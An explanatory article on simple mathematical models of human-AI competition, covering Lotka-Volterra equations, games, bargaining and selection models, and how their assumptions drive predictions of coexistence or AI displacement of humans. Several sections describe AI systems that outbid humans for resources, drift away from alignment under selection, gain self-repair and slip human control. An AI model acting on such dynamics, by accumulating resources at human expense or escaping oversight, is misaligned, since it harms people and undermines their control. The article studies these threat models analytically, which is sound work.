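# How the assumptions of simple human-AI competition models shape their long-run predictions

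## What human-AI competition models are and how they reach a prediction

A human-AI competition model is a small mathematical model in which humans and AI systems affect each other's growth, resources or payoffs. The modeler writes a few rules for how each side gains and loses, then works out what happens if those rules keep applying. The usual question is whether the two sides coexist in the long run or AI displaces humans, who lose their numbers, resources or role to it. Most such models date from 2025 and 2026, but the mathematics is much older. Some comes from ecology, where it describes species that live off the same food, and some from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

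### The competition equations

The ecological version starts with one population on its own. Let H be the number of humans or, on another reading, the amount of land, energy or output in human hands. While H is small it grows at a steady proportional rate, rH. Growth slows as H fills its surroundings and stops at the carrying capacity KH, the largest H that the available resources can support:

dH/dt = rH·H(1 − H/KH)

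Here dH/dt is the speed at which H changes. Between the mid-1920s and the mid-1930s Vito Volterra, Alfred Lotka and Georgy Gause worked out how to add a rival. Their equations treat the rival as extra crowding. With A for the amount of AI:

dH/dt = rH·H(1 − (H + aA)/KH)

dA/dt = rA·A(1 − (A + bH)/KA)

The coefficient a converts AI into human equivalents. If a = 0.5, one more unit of AI slows human growth half as much as one more unit of humans would. If a = 1.2, it slows human growth 1.2 times as much. Similarly, the coefficient b converts humans into AI equivalents when calculating how much they slow AI growth.

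H and A are the state variables, the quantities that change as the model runs. The r's, the K's, a and b are parameters, numbers the modeller supplies. Economists would call the parameters exogenous (set from outside the model) and the state variables endogenous (determined within it). The functional form is the mathematical shape of a relationship. In these equations it is a straight line, so each added unit of crowding lowers the proportional growth rate by the same amount.

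*Can a More Variable Species Win Interspecific Competition?* points out that the classical model leaves resources implicit, so competition works entirely through a term proportional to H times A. *Data Science and the Art of Modelling* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2018) traces that product to Lotka and Volterra. Lotka had chemical reactions in mind. Volterra was trying to explain why predatory fish made up more of the Adriatic catch during the First World War, and he reasoned by analogy with colliding atoms in a gas. Both were writing about predators and prey, and the competition equations keep the same product. Fish do run into each other more or less at random, but it is a further assumption that a data centre and a farm compete in proportion to the product of their numbers, and ecology has no counterpart to Newton's laws from which to derive it.

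### Four possible outcomes

An equilibrium is a state from which the model does not move. To find the equilibria, set KH = KA = 1, so that each side's size is a fraction of what it could reach alone. Human growth stops if H = 0 or if H + aA = 1. AI growth stops if A = 0 or if A + bH = 1. Combining these conditions gives an empty world, humans alone at 1, AI alone at 1, and a mixed state:

H = (1 − a)/(1 − ab), A = (1 − b)/(1 − ab)

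An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if it is stable, meaning that the model returns to it after a small change in either population. Suppose humans are alone at 1 and a trace of AI appears. Since A is almost zero, the crowding on AI is just b, and its proportional growth rate is rA(1 − b). AI grows if b is below 1 and dies out if b is above 1. Now suppose AI is alone at 1 with a few humans left. Their proportional growth rate is rH(1 − a), so they recover if a is below 1 and dwindle if it is above 1. Two populations that compete in this way cannot cycle forever, so these two tests determine where they can end up.

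| Coefficients | A trace of AI among humans | A few humans among AI | Long-run outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a < 1, b > 1 | dies out | recover | humans exclude AI | a = 0.5, b = 1.2: H = 1, A = 0 |
| a > 1, b < 1 | grows | die out | AI excludes humans | a = 1.2, b = 0.5: H = 0, A = 1 |
| a < 1, b < 1 | grows | recover | coexistence | a = b = 0.5: H = A = 0.67 |
| a > 1, b > 1 | dies out | die out | the starting point decides | a = b = 1.5: H = 1 or A = 1 |

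Ramesh and Hall (2025), in *On the Cause and Consequences of Coinfection*, a paper on parasites that share a host, state that for two species to coexist, each must hold back its own growth more than it holds back its competitor's. A population that reaches its own limits first leaves room for the other. Even specialists can misstate this rule. Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Wars*, state that whichever population has the head start wins when both coefficients are above 1 or both are below it. The invasion tests show that this holds only when both are above 1.

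In the coexistence example, each side settles at 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. Both persist, but humans end up a third below the level they would have had alone, so coexistence can still involve a large human loss. When a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, the formula for the mixed state gives H = −0.5. A population can't be negative, so no mixed equilibrium exists, and humans decline towards zero while AI rises to 1. The decline can be very slow. If rH is 1% a year, the human population shrinks by 0.2% a year once AI has reached 1, and takes about 350 years to halve.

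The last row of the table describes bistability, in which the same parameters allow two stable outcomes. A mixed equilibrium exists at H = A = 0.4, but even the smallest deviation from it grows. *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* reports this pattern in laboratory experiments. The experiments paired four species of microbe in all six possible ways and started each pair twice, once with each species making up 99% of the cells. In all six pairs, the species that began in the majority excluded the other, usually within one or two rounds of regrowth.

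In the bistable case, growth rates can determine which population survives, while in the other three rows they affect only the speed. For example, suppose a = b = 1.5, with humans starting at 0.1 and AI at 0.01. If the growth rates are equal, AI disappears because of the human head start. If AI grows ten times as fast, it overtakes humans while both populations are still small, and humans disappear.

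The threshold of 1 depends on the two carrying capacities being equal. In general, a few humans can recover among AI only if a·KA is less than KH. The earlier example, with a = b = 0.5 and KH = 1, gave comfortable coexistence. If AI's carrying capacity is raised to 2.5, a·KA becomes 1.25 and AI excludes humans, because there is more AI, even though each unit does no more harm than before. The size of a is therefore not enough to draw a conclusion without the carrying capacities and the units in which the modeller counts AI.

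### Games, and strategies that spread

Game-theoretic models start from choices instead of amounts. A game has players, a set of options for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under each combination of options. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing its own option while the others keep theirs.

A result can fit that definition without being good for anyone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a game among firms, each of which chooses what fraction of its workforce to replace with AI. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces every firm's sales. In the limiting case where all tasks are equally easy to automate, every firm replaces its entire human workforce, even though all would earn higher profits if they held back together. In an invented example with two firms, automating saves the firm that does it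 3 and costs each firm 2 in lost sales. Each firm therefore gains 1 by automating, whatever the other does. If both automate, each saves 3 but loses 4, so both are worse off than if neither had. The firms could not rely on a promise to hold back, because each would still gain by breaking it.

Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, so the definition alone does not yield a prediction. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on a board game in which two players each propose who should take each disk, and both are penalized wherever they disagree. Any division they agree on is an equilibrium, even one that gives every disk to one player, because a player who proposed something else would only add a penalty. With five disks, there are 32 such divisions. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations of the Stag Hunt, in which two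 hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Pairings of AI and human-like players mostly settled on the stag, but some ended with hares or with an even mixture. As in the bistable case above, the outcome depends on something besides the payoffs.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, consider the main limitation of the Nash approach to be its assumption that players are rational, self-interested and trying to maximise their own payoff. Evolutionary game theory does not make that assumption. It models a population whose members follow fixed strategies, and strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, whether or not anyone reasons about them.

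One of the games that Doreswamy and Horstmanshof apply to humans and AI is Hawk-Dove, in which hawks fight over a prize and doves give way. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and the loser of a fight loses 10. Two hawks then average −3 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 4 and the dove nothing, and two doves get 2 each. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 7p on average and a dove earns 2 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.4. Doves do better and spread when p is above 0.4, and hawks do when it is below, so a mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves is stable. This is a mixture of strategies, so it doesn't by itself show whether humans and AI both persist. To predict that, a modeller has to add a rule connecting payoffs to survival.

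Selection models have their own version of the invasion test, in which a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare variant cannot spread among those who follow it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this test to a population of AI systems aligned with human interests, where the rare variant is a less aligned system. The test resembles the ecological one because, as mathematicians have shown, the two-species Lotka-Volterra equations are equivalent to a selection process among three strategies. The families of models differ much more in what a modeller has to specify than in the kind of mathematics that follows.

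### From Butler's letter to the models of 2026

The idea that machines and humans form two interdependent populations is older than these equations. In June 1863 Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler expected machines to become the dominant race and humans to live under them much as horses and dogs live under humans. Machines would treat people well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Today this would be called mutualism, a relationship in which each party does better than it would without the other. It depends on machines needing humans, and Butler recognized that they would do so only until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought that day was very remote, but still ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine.

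Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, returned to this condition when it seemed less remote. They expected artificial organisms that could reproduce and evolve to appear within fifty to a hundred years. At first, they argued, humans would modify the organisms' designs for the benefit of both sides. Later the organisms might take over their own redesign, become as capable as humans and compete with them. The essay contains no equations for the two populations. By then, however, modellers had borrowed the competition equations from biology to represent new technologies replacing old ones, as *Resource competition and technological diversity* describes, so applying them to humans and artificial organisms was a natural step.

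Formal models that treat humans and AI as two coupled parties have become numerous only recently. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, simulates four linked quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points on a grid, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7.0% to a low-benefit state in which the system stayed stuck. The outcome depended most on the initial level of AI development. Because Chakraborty chose the grid, the 52.5% is a share of the chosen starting points, not a probability of coexistence. Chakraborty also proves that every starting point leads to a single equilibrium if the parameters satisfy a certain condition. That condition cannot hold for the simulated version, because its runs ended in three different places.

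Two models from November 2026 directly address Butler's question. Lo and Zhao open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) with a line from his letter and ask when natural selection among AI systems favours those that help humans. Mohseni treats humans and AI systems as bargaining over a shared stock of resources.

### Why the long run magnifies early choices

Some forecasts hold up well even when their estimates are far off. Farmer and Belin estimated when computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain, and remarked that an error of a factor of 1,000 would move the date by only twenty years. This follows from their assumption that computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years. If a quantity grows exponentially at a steady rate, a large error in the estimate leads to a relatively small error in the date when the quantity passes a given level.

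A question about which side persists works the other way. Return to the few humans living among a full complement of AI, with rH = 2% a year and b = 0.5. If a = 0.95, they grow by 0.1% a year. If a = 1.05, they shrink by 0.1% a year. After ten years the two versions differ by about 2%, and after a thousand years by a factor of about seven. In the limit one has humans holding steady at H = 0.095 and the other has none. Reading off an equilibrium means letting time run for ever, and then the only thing that matters about a small growth rate is whether it is positive or negative. (The value a = 1, where the outcome switches, is an example of a bifurcation.)

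Adding a term to the equations can change the prediction as much as changing the numbers can. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the model predicts coexistence at H = 0.33 and A = 0.83. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* shows that adding the same loss rate to both populations acts like a change in the competition coefficients that favours the faster grower. If that rate is 0.4 per unit of time, with rH = 1 and rA = 4, the effective value of a rises to 1.2 and that of b falls to 0.33, so humans die out. The growth rates did not affect the outcome without the loss, but they determine it here. An added term can also favour coexistence. *Multi-species coexistence in Lotka-Volterra competitive systems with crowding effects* shows that an extra penalty on high density guarantees that the competitors coexist.

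The pair of equations for H and A already contains most of the choices that a builder or a judge of such a model has to test:

- The outcome, the baseline and the date. H = 0.67 counts as coexistence if the standard is survival, and as a loss if the standard is the world before AI.
- The sign of the interaction. The minus sign in front of each bracketed fraction makes every unit of AI a burden on humans and the reverse. Butler's conjecture needs at least some of the effects to be positive.
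- The contested resource. KH and KA stand in for land, energy, chips and everything else, without any account of what uses them up or who can make more.
- The shape of the curves. Crowding reduces growth along a straight line, where a curve that levels off might look just as plausible.
- The way the parties decide. Nobody in these equations chooses anything. Affili and colleagues let one population choose how hard to attack, and the other can then vanish in finite time instead of dwindling for ever.
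- Who counts as one party. H lumps together the owner of a data centre and the worker it replaces, whereas the players in *The AI Layoff Trap* are firms.
- The quantities held fixed, and the range of values tried. The coefficients and carrying capacities stay constant for all time, including those that describe AI, the party whose abilities are changing fastest.

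## Stating which outcome is predicted, against what baseline and by when

A modeller who predicts that humans and AI will coexist must state what would count as failure before anyone can test the prediction. Ecologists have studied coexistence for almost a century without agreeing on a definition. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) report in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* that current methods define it in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Their glossary defines it relative to a stated span of space and time.

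A loose definition can make the prediction impossible to get wrong. Chakraborty defines a "coexistence equilibrium" as any state in which the model's variables stop changing, regardless of how humans fare, and proves that at least one exists. A state in which AI dominates would therefore qualify. The simulations described earlier distinguish coexistence from domination, so the proof has no bearing on how often humans do well in them.

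### Three criteria and one trajectory

The weakest criterion is that human numbers do not fall to zero. A second is that humans keep a stated share of resources, and a third is that they are at least as well off as before AI. Lo and Zhao count humans and AI as coexisting if both populations keep growing, and count AI as eliminating humans if the human population tends to zero. Mohseni uses the third criterion.

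Coexistence needs a precise definition. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) points out that two species living side by side may not be coexisting, since one may be heading for extinction. Requiring that neither species' numbers tend to zero rules this out, but still allows repeated collapses. In one of Lo and Zhao's cases, AI systems cannot recover from a failure without human repair. AI numbers therefore crash when humans become scarce, which prevents human numbers from tending to zero. In the simulated run, humans decline, AI collapses, humans recover, and AI starts growing again. *Persistence in fluctuating environments for interacting structured populations* (2013) describes a stricter condition, uniform persistence, which requires every population to stay above a fixed floor in the long run. For humans, a floor of a million people would be a very different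 prediction from a floor of five billion.

The same trajectory can meet one criterion and fail another. This example uses the competition equations again with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, but H now stands for the income humans receive, relative to its level before AI. The number of people is constant. The maximum growth rates are 2% a year for H and 20% for A, and A starts at 0.01.

| Year | Human income H | AI income A | Human share of the total |
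|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 53% |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 42% |
| long run | 0.33 | 0.83 | 29% |

Nobody dies out, so the trajectory passes the first criterion. It also meets the usual ecological definition of coexistence in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026), which is a stable equilibrium with every species present. But it fails the third criterion, because people end up with a third of the income they had. Whether it passes the second depends on the required share and the date. For example, humans hold more than half of the total in year 100 but less than half in year 200.

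The finding that humans fail the third criterion assumes that a unit of income benefits them as much as it did before. In Mohseni's model, AI can raise the productivity of the resources humans hold. If productivity tripled, humans could live as well as before on a third of their old resources. If it rose a hundredfold, they would need only 1%, so they could fail almost any share criterion and still be as well off. Mohseni accepts that growth lets humans meet their needs with a smaller share of resources, but adds that technology can reduce their need for land, food and energy only up to a point.

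"Before AI" is also a different baseline from "without AI". In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population would grow even without AI. Suppose it would grow by 4% per generation, and that abundant AI would add 10 percentage points to that rate if all of it helped humans and subtract 10 if none did. The outcome then depends on the aligned share, the fraction of AI instances that spend resources on helping humans. The population keeps growing if this share is above 0.3, but more slowly than it would without AI if the share is below 0.5. At 0.4, it grows by 2% per generation. This is coexistence by Lo and Zhao's criterion, even though after twenty generations there are a third fewer humans than there would have been without AI.

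### What a bargain guarantees

Mohseni's bargaining model has two reference points. The no-interaction baseline is what each side would have without the other, which for humans is their payoff before AI. The disagreement point is what each side would get if they failed to reach an agreement. Either side can refuse a deal that is worse than disagreement, so bargaining guarantees each side at least its disagreement payoff, but not its baseline. If the AI can take or bid away some of what humans had, the humans' disagreement point is below their baseline, and accepting a loss relative to that baseline can be their best option.

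In Mohseni's formula, a share x of the resources gives humans a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, both s and x are 1, so the payoff is 0.63. Now suppose that:

- AI raises s to 3.
- Humans would lose half of their old payoff if bargaining failed, which puts their disagreement point at 0.32.
- The AI doesn't care about humans. With all the resources it could produce 1 with human help and 0.5 without it, and humans can supply that help as long as they keep 5% of the resources.

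John Nash's standard bargaining rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement. With equal bargaining power, humans get 29% of the resources and a payoff of 0.58, while the AI gets a payoff of 0.71. Nobody fights, and no other division would help one side without hurting the other. Both sides do much better than if bargaining had failed, but humans are about 8% worse off than if the two had never met.

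A deal that gave humans between a third and half of the resources would have brought their payoff back above 0.63 and still benefited the AI. If the AI had all the bargaining power, the human payoff would drop to 0.32. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters and found that, with an AI that does not care about humans, some division would leave both sides above their baselines in 62.3% of them, but bargaining produced such a division in only 36.8%. The percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, but the gap between them comes from the AI's bargaining power.

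One objection is that an AI that doesn't need humans could leave them alone. Humans would then lose nothing if bargaining failed, so no bargain could leave them worse off than their pre-AI baseline. Mohseni agrees, and separates two claims. The first is that the relationship stops being mutualistic once the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them. The second is that humans end up worse off than before AI, which holds only if they lose something when bargaining fails.

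Mohseni replies that this loss does not require a war, only that the AI outbid humans for land, energy and materials. If a household has an income of 100 and spends 30 on food, rent and energy, and AI demand triples those prices, the same purchases cost 90. The household then has 10 left for everything else instead of 70. Mohseni notes that even the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most humans may keep well-paid jobs, concedes that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI.

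The reply depends on the AI wanting the same resources as humans, and on supply not expanding enough for both. Ownership also matters, because the bidding that impoverishes tenants could enrich landlords, who would collect the higher rent. In Mohseni's extension to several human groups, the average human can be above the baseline while most humans are below it. Anyone making a prediction with the third criterion therefore has to specify whether it is about the average or about most people.

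### How long the long run takes

Each criterion also needs a date. *Coexistence in the face of uncertainty* (2015) notes that every real population is finite and so eventually goes extinct. Without a time limit, "humans never die out" is therefore false whatever AI does. Passing a formal test for coexistence does not guarantee long survival either. *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment* (2019) shows that a species can pass the usual test while its time to extinction grows only as the 0.01 power of its population size, so a population a thousand times larger would last just 7% longer. A testable version of the first criterion would give a minimum number of people, a year, and the probability of staying above that minimum until then.

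A reader can also mistake a passing phase for the final outcome. *Characterizing Long Transients in Consumer–Resource Systems With Group Defense* uses the term "long transient" for behaviour that looks settled for a long time but isn't. In the table above, human income is down by only 1% after 25 years, and someone who looked only that far ahead might conclude that AI had little effect on it.

Lo and Zhao find a much longer delay. They start with 101 equally common types of AI whose aligned shares range from 0 to 1. For 40 AI generations, each one cycle of training and deployment, humans penalise self-directed behaviour and reward help. The penalties and rewards then stop, and helping humans benefits an AI only because humans are more likely to restore helpful systems after a failure.

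Lo and Zhao run this in three settings, which differ in how often failures happen, how much a system gives up by helping and how accurately humans identify helpful systems. The long-run aligned shares are 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, but the share averages at least 0.87 in all three settings over the first human generation after control ends. The median time to come within 0.05 of the long-run share ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. In this example, sustained human growth requires an aligned share of one third once AI is abundant. The setting that ends at 0.20 falls well short of that, but measurements of alignment during the first human generation would show no sign of the shortfall.

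Lo and Zhao take a human generation to be 25 to 30 years, so 12 to 45 generations last 300 to 1,350 years. This assumes fifty AI generations per human generation, or one every six or seven months. If an AI generation took three months, the same 600 to 2,200 AI generations would take 150 to 550 years. If it took a year, they would take 600 to 2,200 years. Both conversions assume that the risk of failure and the cost of helping per AI generation stay the same.

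The adjustment is slow when the competing types grow at nearly the same rate. If the favoured type starts at a fraction z of its rival's numbers, Lo and Zhao prove that the average time it needs to catch up is at least ln(1/z) divided by its growth advantage. For a type that starts at 1% of its rival's numbers and grows 0.5% faster per AI generation, this lower bound is 4.6/0.005, or about 920 AI generations.

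Other parameters make it much faster. Suppose humans restore helpful and self-directed systems equally often, and helping costs an AI 5% of its resources. In fifty AI generations, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems falls to about 0.077 of its starting value. Aligned systems that started with a hundred-to-one majority would lose it within two human generations, or 50 to 60 years.

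It is unlikely that the frequency of failures, the cost of helping and the AI's ability to repair itself would all stay fixed for 300 years, let alone 1,350. Even the fastest of the three adjustments takes 600 six-month cycles, and the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, dates from 2017, only about nineteen cycles ago. Lo and Zhao argue that AI may become better at repairing itself. They also acknowledge that most of their results assume AI behaviour has already adjusted to current conditions, and that delays could change the outcome when several conditions shift at once. If the parameters change faster than the AI population adjusts, a long-run share of 0.20 shows that selection is currently pushing alignment down, but the share may never reach that level.

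A modeller can check whether the long-run outcome is a good guide to a given date by running the model to that date and comparing the two. *Impulsive Fire Disturbance in a Savanna Model* compares the state of a tree and grass model after about 30 years with its long-run state. The two are close for most parameter values, but not near those where the long-run outcome switches, because change is slower there. In Lo and Zhao's three settings, the same comparison shows a large gap, with an aligned share of at least 0.87 over the first 25 to 30 years and 0.48 or less in the long run. That early period could still be valuable. Ecologists who recognise that a desirable state is a long transient can try to prolong it, and humans in Lo and Zhao's model would have several generations to improve the incentives before most of the alignment was gone.

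## Choosing the sign of the interaction: competition, mutualism or dependence

The modeller chooses the two minus signs in the competition equations, and changing them can change the long-run outcome even if all the numbers stay the same.

Ecologists classify relationships between two species by whether each species' effect on the other is positive, negative or neutral. *MMinte*, a program that predicts how microbes affect one another, compares each species' growth alongside another species with its growth alone. It counts a change of more than 10% as a positive or negative interaction.

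Dependence is a separate choice from the sign of the interaction. *Prevalence of mutualism in a simple model of microbial co-evolution* (2022) distinguishes the effect one species has on another from a species' ability to grow by itself. For example, an AI company that sells to humans but could survive on sales to other AI systems benefits from humans without depending on them.

The table shows what each choice of sign determines in Lotka-Volterra equations. Both carrying capacities are set to 1, and *a* is the strength of AI's effect on humans.

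| AI's effect on humans | Humans' effect on AI | Can AI grow alone? | Name | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | yes | competition | a few humans among AI recover only if a < 1 |
| − | + | yes | parasitism | they persist only if a < 1 |
| − | + | no | predation | they always persist |
| + | + | yes | mutualism | they always persist, if they can also grow alone |

Humans hinder AI in the first row and benefit it in the second, but the condition for a small human population to grow among AI is the same in both. The outcome changes in the third row, where AI cannot grow without humans.

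### Turning harm into benefit

Reversing both minus signs in the competition equations gives:

dH/dt = rH·H(1 − H + aA)

dA/dt = rA·A(1 − A + bH)

Because both interaction terms now have plus signs, a few humans among AI at its carrying capacity grow at the rate rH(1 + a), which is positive for every positive a. A small amount of AI among humans also grows, so neither side can displace the other. If ab is below 1, humans settle at H = (1 + a)/(1 − ab). This is above 1, so the plus signs also leave humans better off than before AI, which meets the strictest criterion in the previous section.

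Each side's growth also increases the other's. If a = b = 0.5, both populations settle at 2. At 0.9 they settle at 10, and at 0.99 at 100. Once ab reaches 1, there is no mixed equilibrium and growth has no limit. If a = b = 1.1, growth rates are 2% a year and both populations start at 1, they become infinite in the equations after 120 years.

Ecologists have long known that simple models of mutualism can predict unlimited growth. *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions* (2013) describes how Robert May added a benefit term to each species' growth equation to avoid "an orgy of mutual benefaction", and notes that his model still allows unlimited growth. In *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism*, Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025) find the same fault in many classical models, which omit the levelling-off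 of benefits that limits real populations.

Two plus signs do not guarantee survival if neither side can live alone. Suppose both populations shrink without the other, so that the 1 in each bracket becomes −1. With a = b = 2, they grow without limit if both start above 1 and die out if both start below it. With a = b = 0.5, they always die out. *Correction to Ecological theory of mutualism* (2024) gives this pattern for mutual dependence in general: a threshold if the benefits are strong and extinction if they are weak. (The original caption had strong and weak the wrong way round.)

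### Jobs as prey, AI as predator

A published model of job displacement uses the original predator-prey equations, with J for the number of human jobs and A for the level of AI technology:

dJ/dt = rJ − αJA

dA/dt = −sA + βJA

Without AI, jobs (J) grow at rate r. AI (A) destroys jobs in proportion to JA, with coefficient α. Without jobs, AI decays at rate s, but jobs stimulate its development in proportion to JA, with coefficient β. The model has two equilibria. The one with no jobs and no AI is unstable. The other is J = s/β and A = r/α. The published analysis describes it as stable and takes it as a sign of a promising future in which workers and AI coexist.

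The second equilibrium is not stable in the sense used here, because after a push the model circles it forever instead of returning to it. With r = 2% and s = 10% a year, a small cycle takes about 140 years. Larger cycles can bring severe job losses. If jobs start at twice their equilibrium level and AI at 1% of its own, jobs rise to 3.2 times their equilibrium level and then fall to 15% of it, a 95% loss from peak to trough, before the cycle repeats.

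Neither jobs nor AI ever reaches zero, because the modeller chose a term, −sA, that makes AI decay without jobs. If that term becomes +sA, AI grows with or without jobs, and jobs fall to zero. If AI can grow alone only up to some limit, jobs survive as long as that limit is below r/α. The conclusion that jobs survive therefore depends on an assumption about how far AI can grow without them, and the model provides no evidence for that assumption.

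In these equations, the average number of jobs over a full cycle is s/β, which depends on neither the rate of job creation nor the rate of displacement. Doubling the rate of job creation, r, would double the average amount of AI and leave average employment unchanged. Setting r = α and s = β only places the equilibrium at J = A = 1. The published analysis treats these equalities as a specially harmonious case, but r is a rate per year and α is a rate per year per unit of AI, so changing the units of AI can make them equal or unequal.

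Other models reach bleak conclusions from the same pair of signs. *New Approach to Modeling Symbiosis in Biological and Social Systems* (2014) uses a different form of equation, in which the parasite grows without limit and the host dies out if the parasite gains enough relative to what the host loses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the predator-prey label to an economy in which AI agents divert resources from human consumption while measured output still looks healthy. Unverified shortcuts in this economy build up as hidden risk, so it usually ends in a sudden breakdown instead of a slow decline.

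### Deriving the sign from production

Instead of choosing a sign, a modeller can work it out from what each side uses and produces. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines alike: both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. With H humans and A machines, output is

Y = T^θ·(pH·H + pA·A)^(1−θ)

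where T is a fixed factor such as land or energy, θ is its share of output, and the p's are the productivities of a human and a machine. Each human needs an amount cH to keep the population constant, and each machine needs cA.

The model extends the pre-industrial economy that *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes. In that economy, land was fixed, so each extra worker added less output than the one before, and the population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive.

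A machine supports humans if it adds more to output than it uses up. Starting from an economy without machines, this happens if (1 − θ)·pA/cA is greater than pH/cH. As an example, set θ = 0.5 and let T, pH, cH and cA all equal 1, so that humans alone settle at 1:

- If pA = 1.5, the first machines each add 0.75 to output and use 1. Humans have to give up resources to sustain them, so the two compete.
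- If pA = 4, the first machines each add 2 and use 1. The surplus can support more people, and the human population can reach 1.33, alongside 0.67 machines.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) plots all the combinations of humans and machines that the economy can sustain and calls the resulting curve the absorption frontier. When productivity, pA, is below 2, more machines always mean fewer humans. When it is above 2, the two numbers rise together at first, and then more machines again mean fewer humans.

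Where an economy ends up on the frontier, and so whether the machines help or harm humans, depends on who owns the land. The human population reaches 1.33 when humans own all the land. Each person then earns only 0.25 from work, down from 0.5 before the machines, and gets the other 0.75 from rent. If machines own all the land, wages fall below what people need and humans die out. In this example, humans have to receive at least 56% of the rent to keep their population at its old level of 1.

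Korinek then lets machine productivity grow indefinitely, and concludes that human wages and numbers fall to zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so humans keep all the rent.
- The fixed factors needed to make human consumption goods are of no value to machines.
- Human labour is essential for something that machines need.

This is the Malthusian race, in which two growing populations compete for a fixed supply of land or energy and the more productive one pushes the other below subsistence. Rising productivity alone does not cause this. In the example, a fixed share of the rent would protect humans, since the share they need falls from 56% to 21% if pA rises from 4 to 10. The danger is that the share they receive shrinks faster than the share they need. Korinek suggests that machines might accumulate resources faster because they are more productive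 or more patient.

### AI that cannot restore itself

The last of Korinek's exceptions is a form of dependence. In Lo and Zhao's case of AI that needs human repair, this dependence prevents human numbers from tending to zero, even if the aligned share is too low to sustain human growth. The proof assumes that AI cannot restore itself after a shared failure, that the human capacity to restore it falls to zero as human numbers do, and that AI's effect on human growth is bounded.

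Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI grows by 20% in a normal generation, but one generation in ten brings a failure, which a fraction h of AI systems survives through human repair. Average log growth per generation is then 0.9·ln(1.2) + 0.1·ln(h), which is negative if h is below 0.19. As the human population shrinks, h falls towards zero, AI shrinks faster than humans do, and its pressure on them eases.

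The ceiling on harm matters because the protection comes only after failures. If the harm could grow without limit, humans might die out before the next failure. The proof also treats populations as continuous quantities, so it doesn't rule out a fall to a number too small for a real population to recover from.

The protection disappears if AI can restore itself well enough. If half of the systems in the example recovered without human help, AI would grow by an average of about 10% per generation even with no humans. Lo and Zhao show that once AI can outgrow humans unaided, the result can become a race. More humans can do more repair, which gives AI more reason to help them, but more AI means more harm if too little of it is aligned.

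The 1,000 simulated runs of this race had the same starting point and parameters and differed only in the timing of failures. Within ten human generations, alignment reached the level that sustains human growth in 52% of the runs. Frequent AI failures helped humans. In one of the runs that reached this level, five failures in the first human generation held AI back long enough for alignment to get there, while in another run with only one failure, humans declined towards zero.

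AI that is only partly independent of humans can lose its incentive to help them. Lo and Zhao give an example in which failures occur in 2% of AI generations and helping takes 10% of an AI's resources. Selection favours not helping at all once AI's own capacity for repair reaches about 20% of the human capacity, even if humans identify helpful systems perfectly.

Humans can become dependent too. In a separate model, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who can manage without AI have 30% fewer children in normal times, but are the only ones who reproduce when AI fails. If AI has a 0.2% chance of failing in each AI generation, and there are fifty AI generations per human generation, selection favours keeping about 32% of people independent. In their example, 40% must be independent for humans to control AI effectively, so reliable AI could leave humans less able to restrain it.

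### Does reciprocity produce stability?

Chakraborty calls for "conditional mutualism under governance", meaning mutualism that institutions keep reversible and open to challenge. The formal model assumes mutual benefit. It scores how well each side's supplies match the other's demands, and this score cannot be negative and is the same in both directions.

The model also assumes that society always moves in the direction that most increases an overall measure of coexistence. This makes the cross-effects symmetric, so if AI helps humans by some amount, humans help AI by the same amount. The formal model therefore cannot represent an AI that gains at human expense, and it excludes predator-prey cycles by assumption.

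It might seem that the stability result follows from this assumed reciprocity, but a two-variable version shows that it does not:

dH/dt = 1 − qH + wA

dA/dt = 1 − qA + wH

Here q is damping, or how strongly each quantity limits itself, and w is the mutual benefit. The full model adds a cubic term that stops runaway growth. The equilibrium is H = A = 1/(q − w), and it is stable if q is greater than w. With q = 1, both sides settle at 1 if w = 0 and at 2 if w = 0.5. If w = −0.5, meaning each side harms the other, they settle at 0.67 and the equilibrium is still stable.

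Stability therefore comes from damping. Stronger reciprocity raises the level at which both sides settle, but it also makes the stability condition harder to meet. Chakraborty's theorem that governance makes stability easier to achieve has a similar explanation, since governance enters the equations as extra damping.

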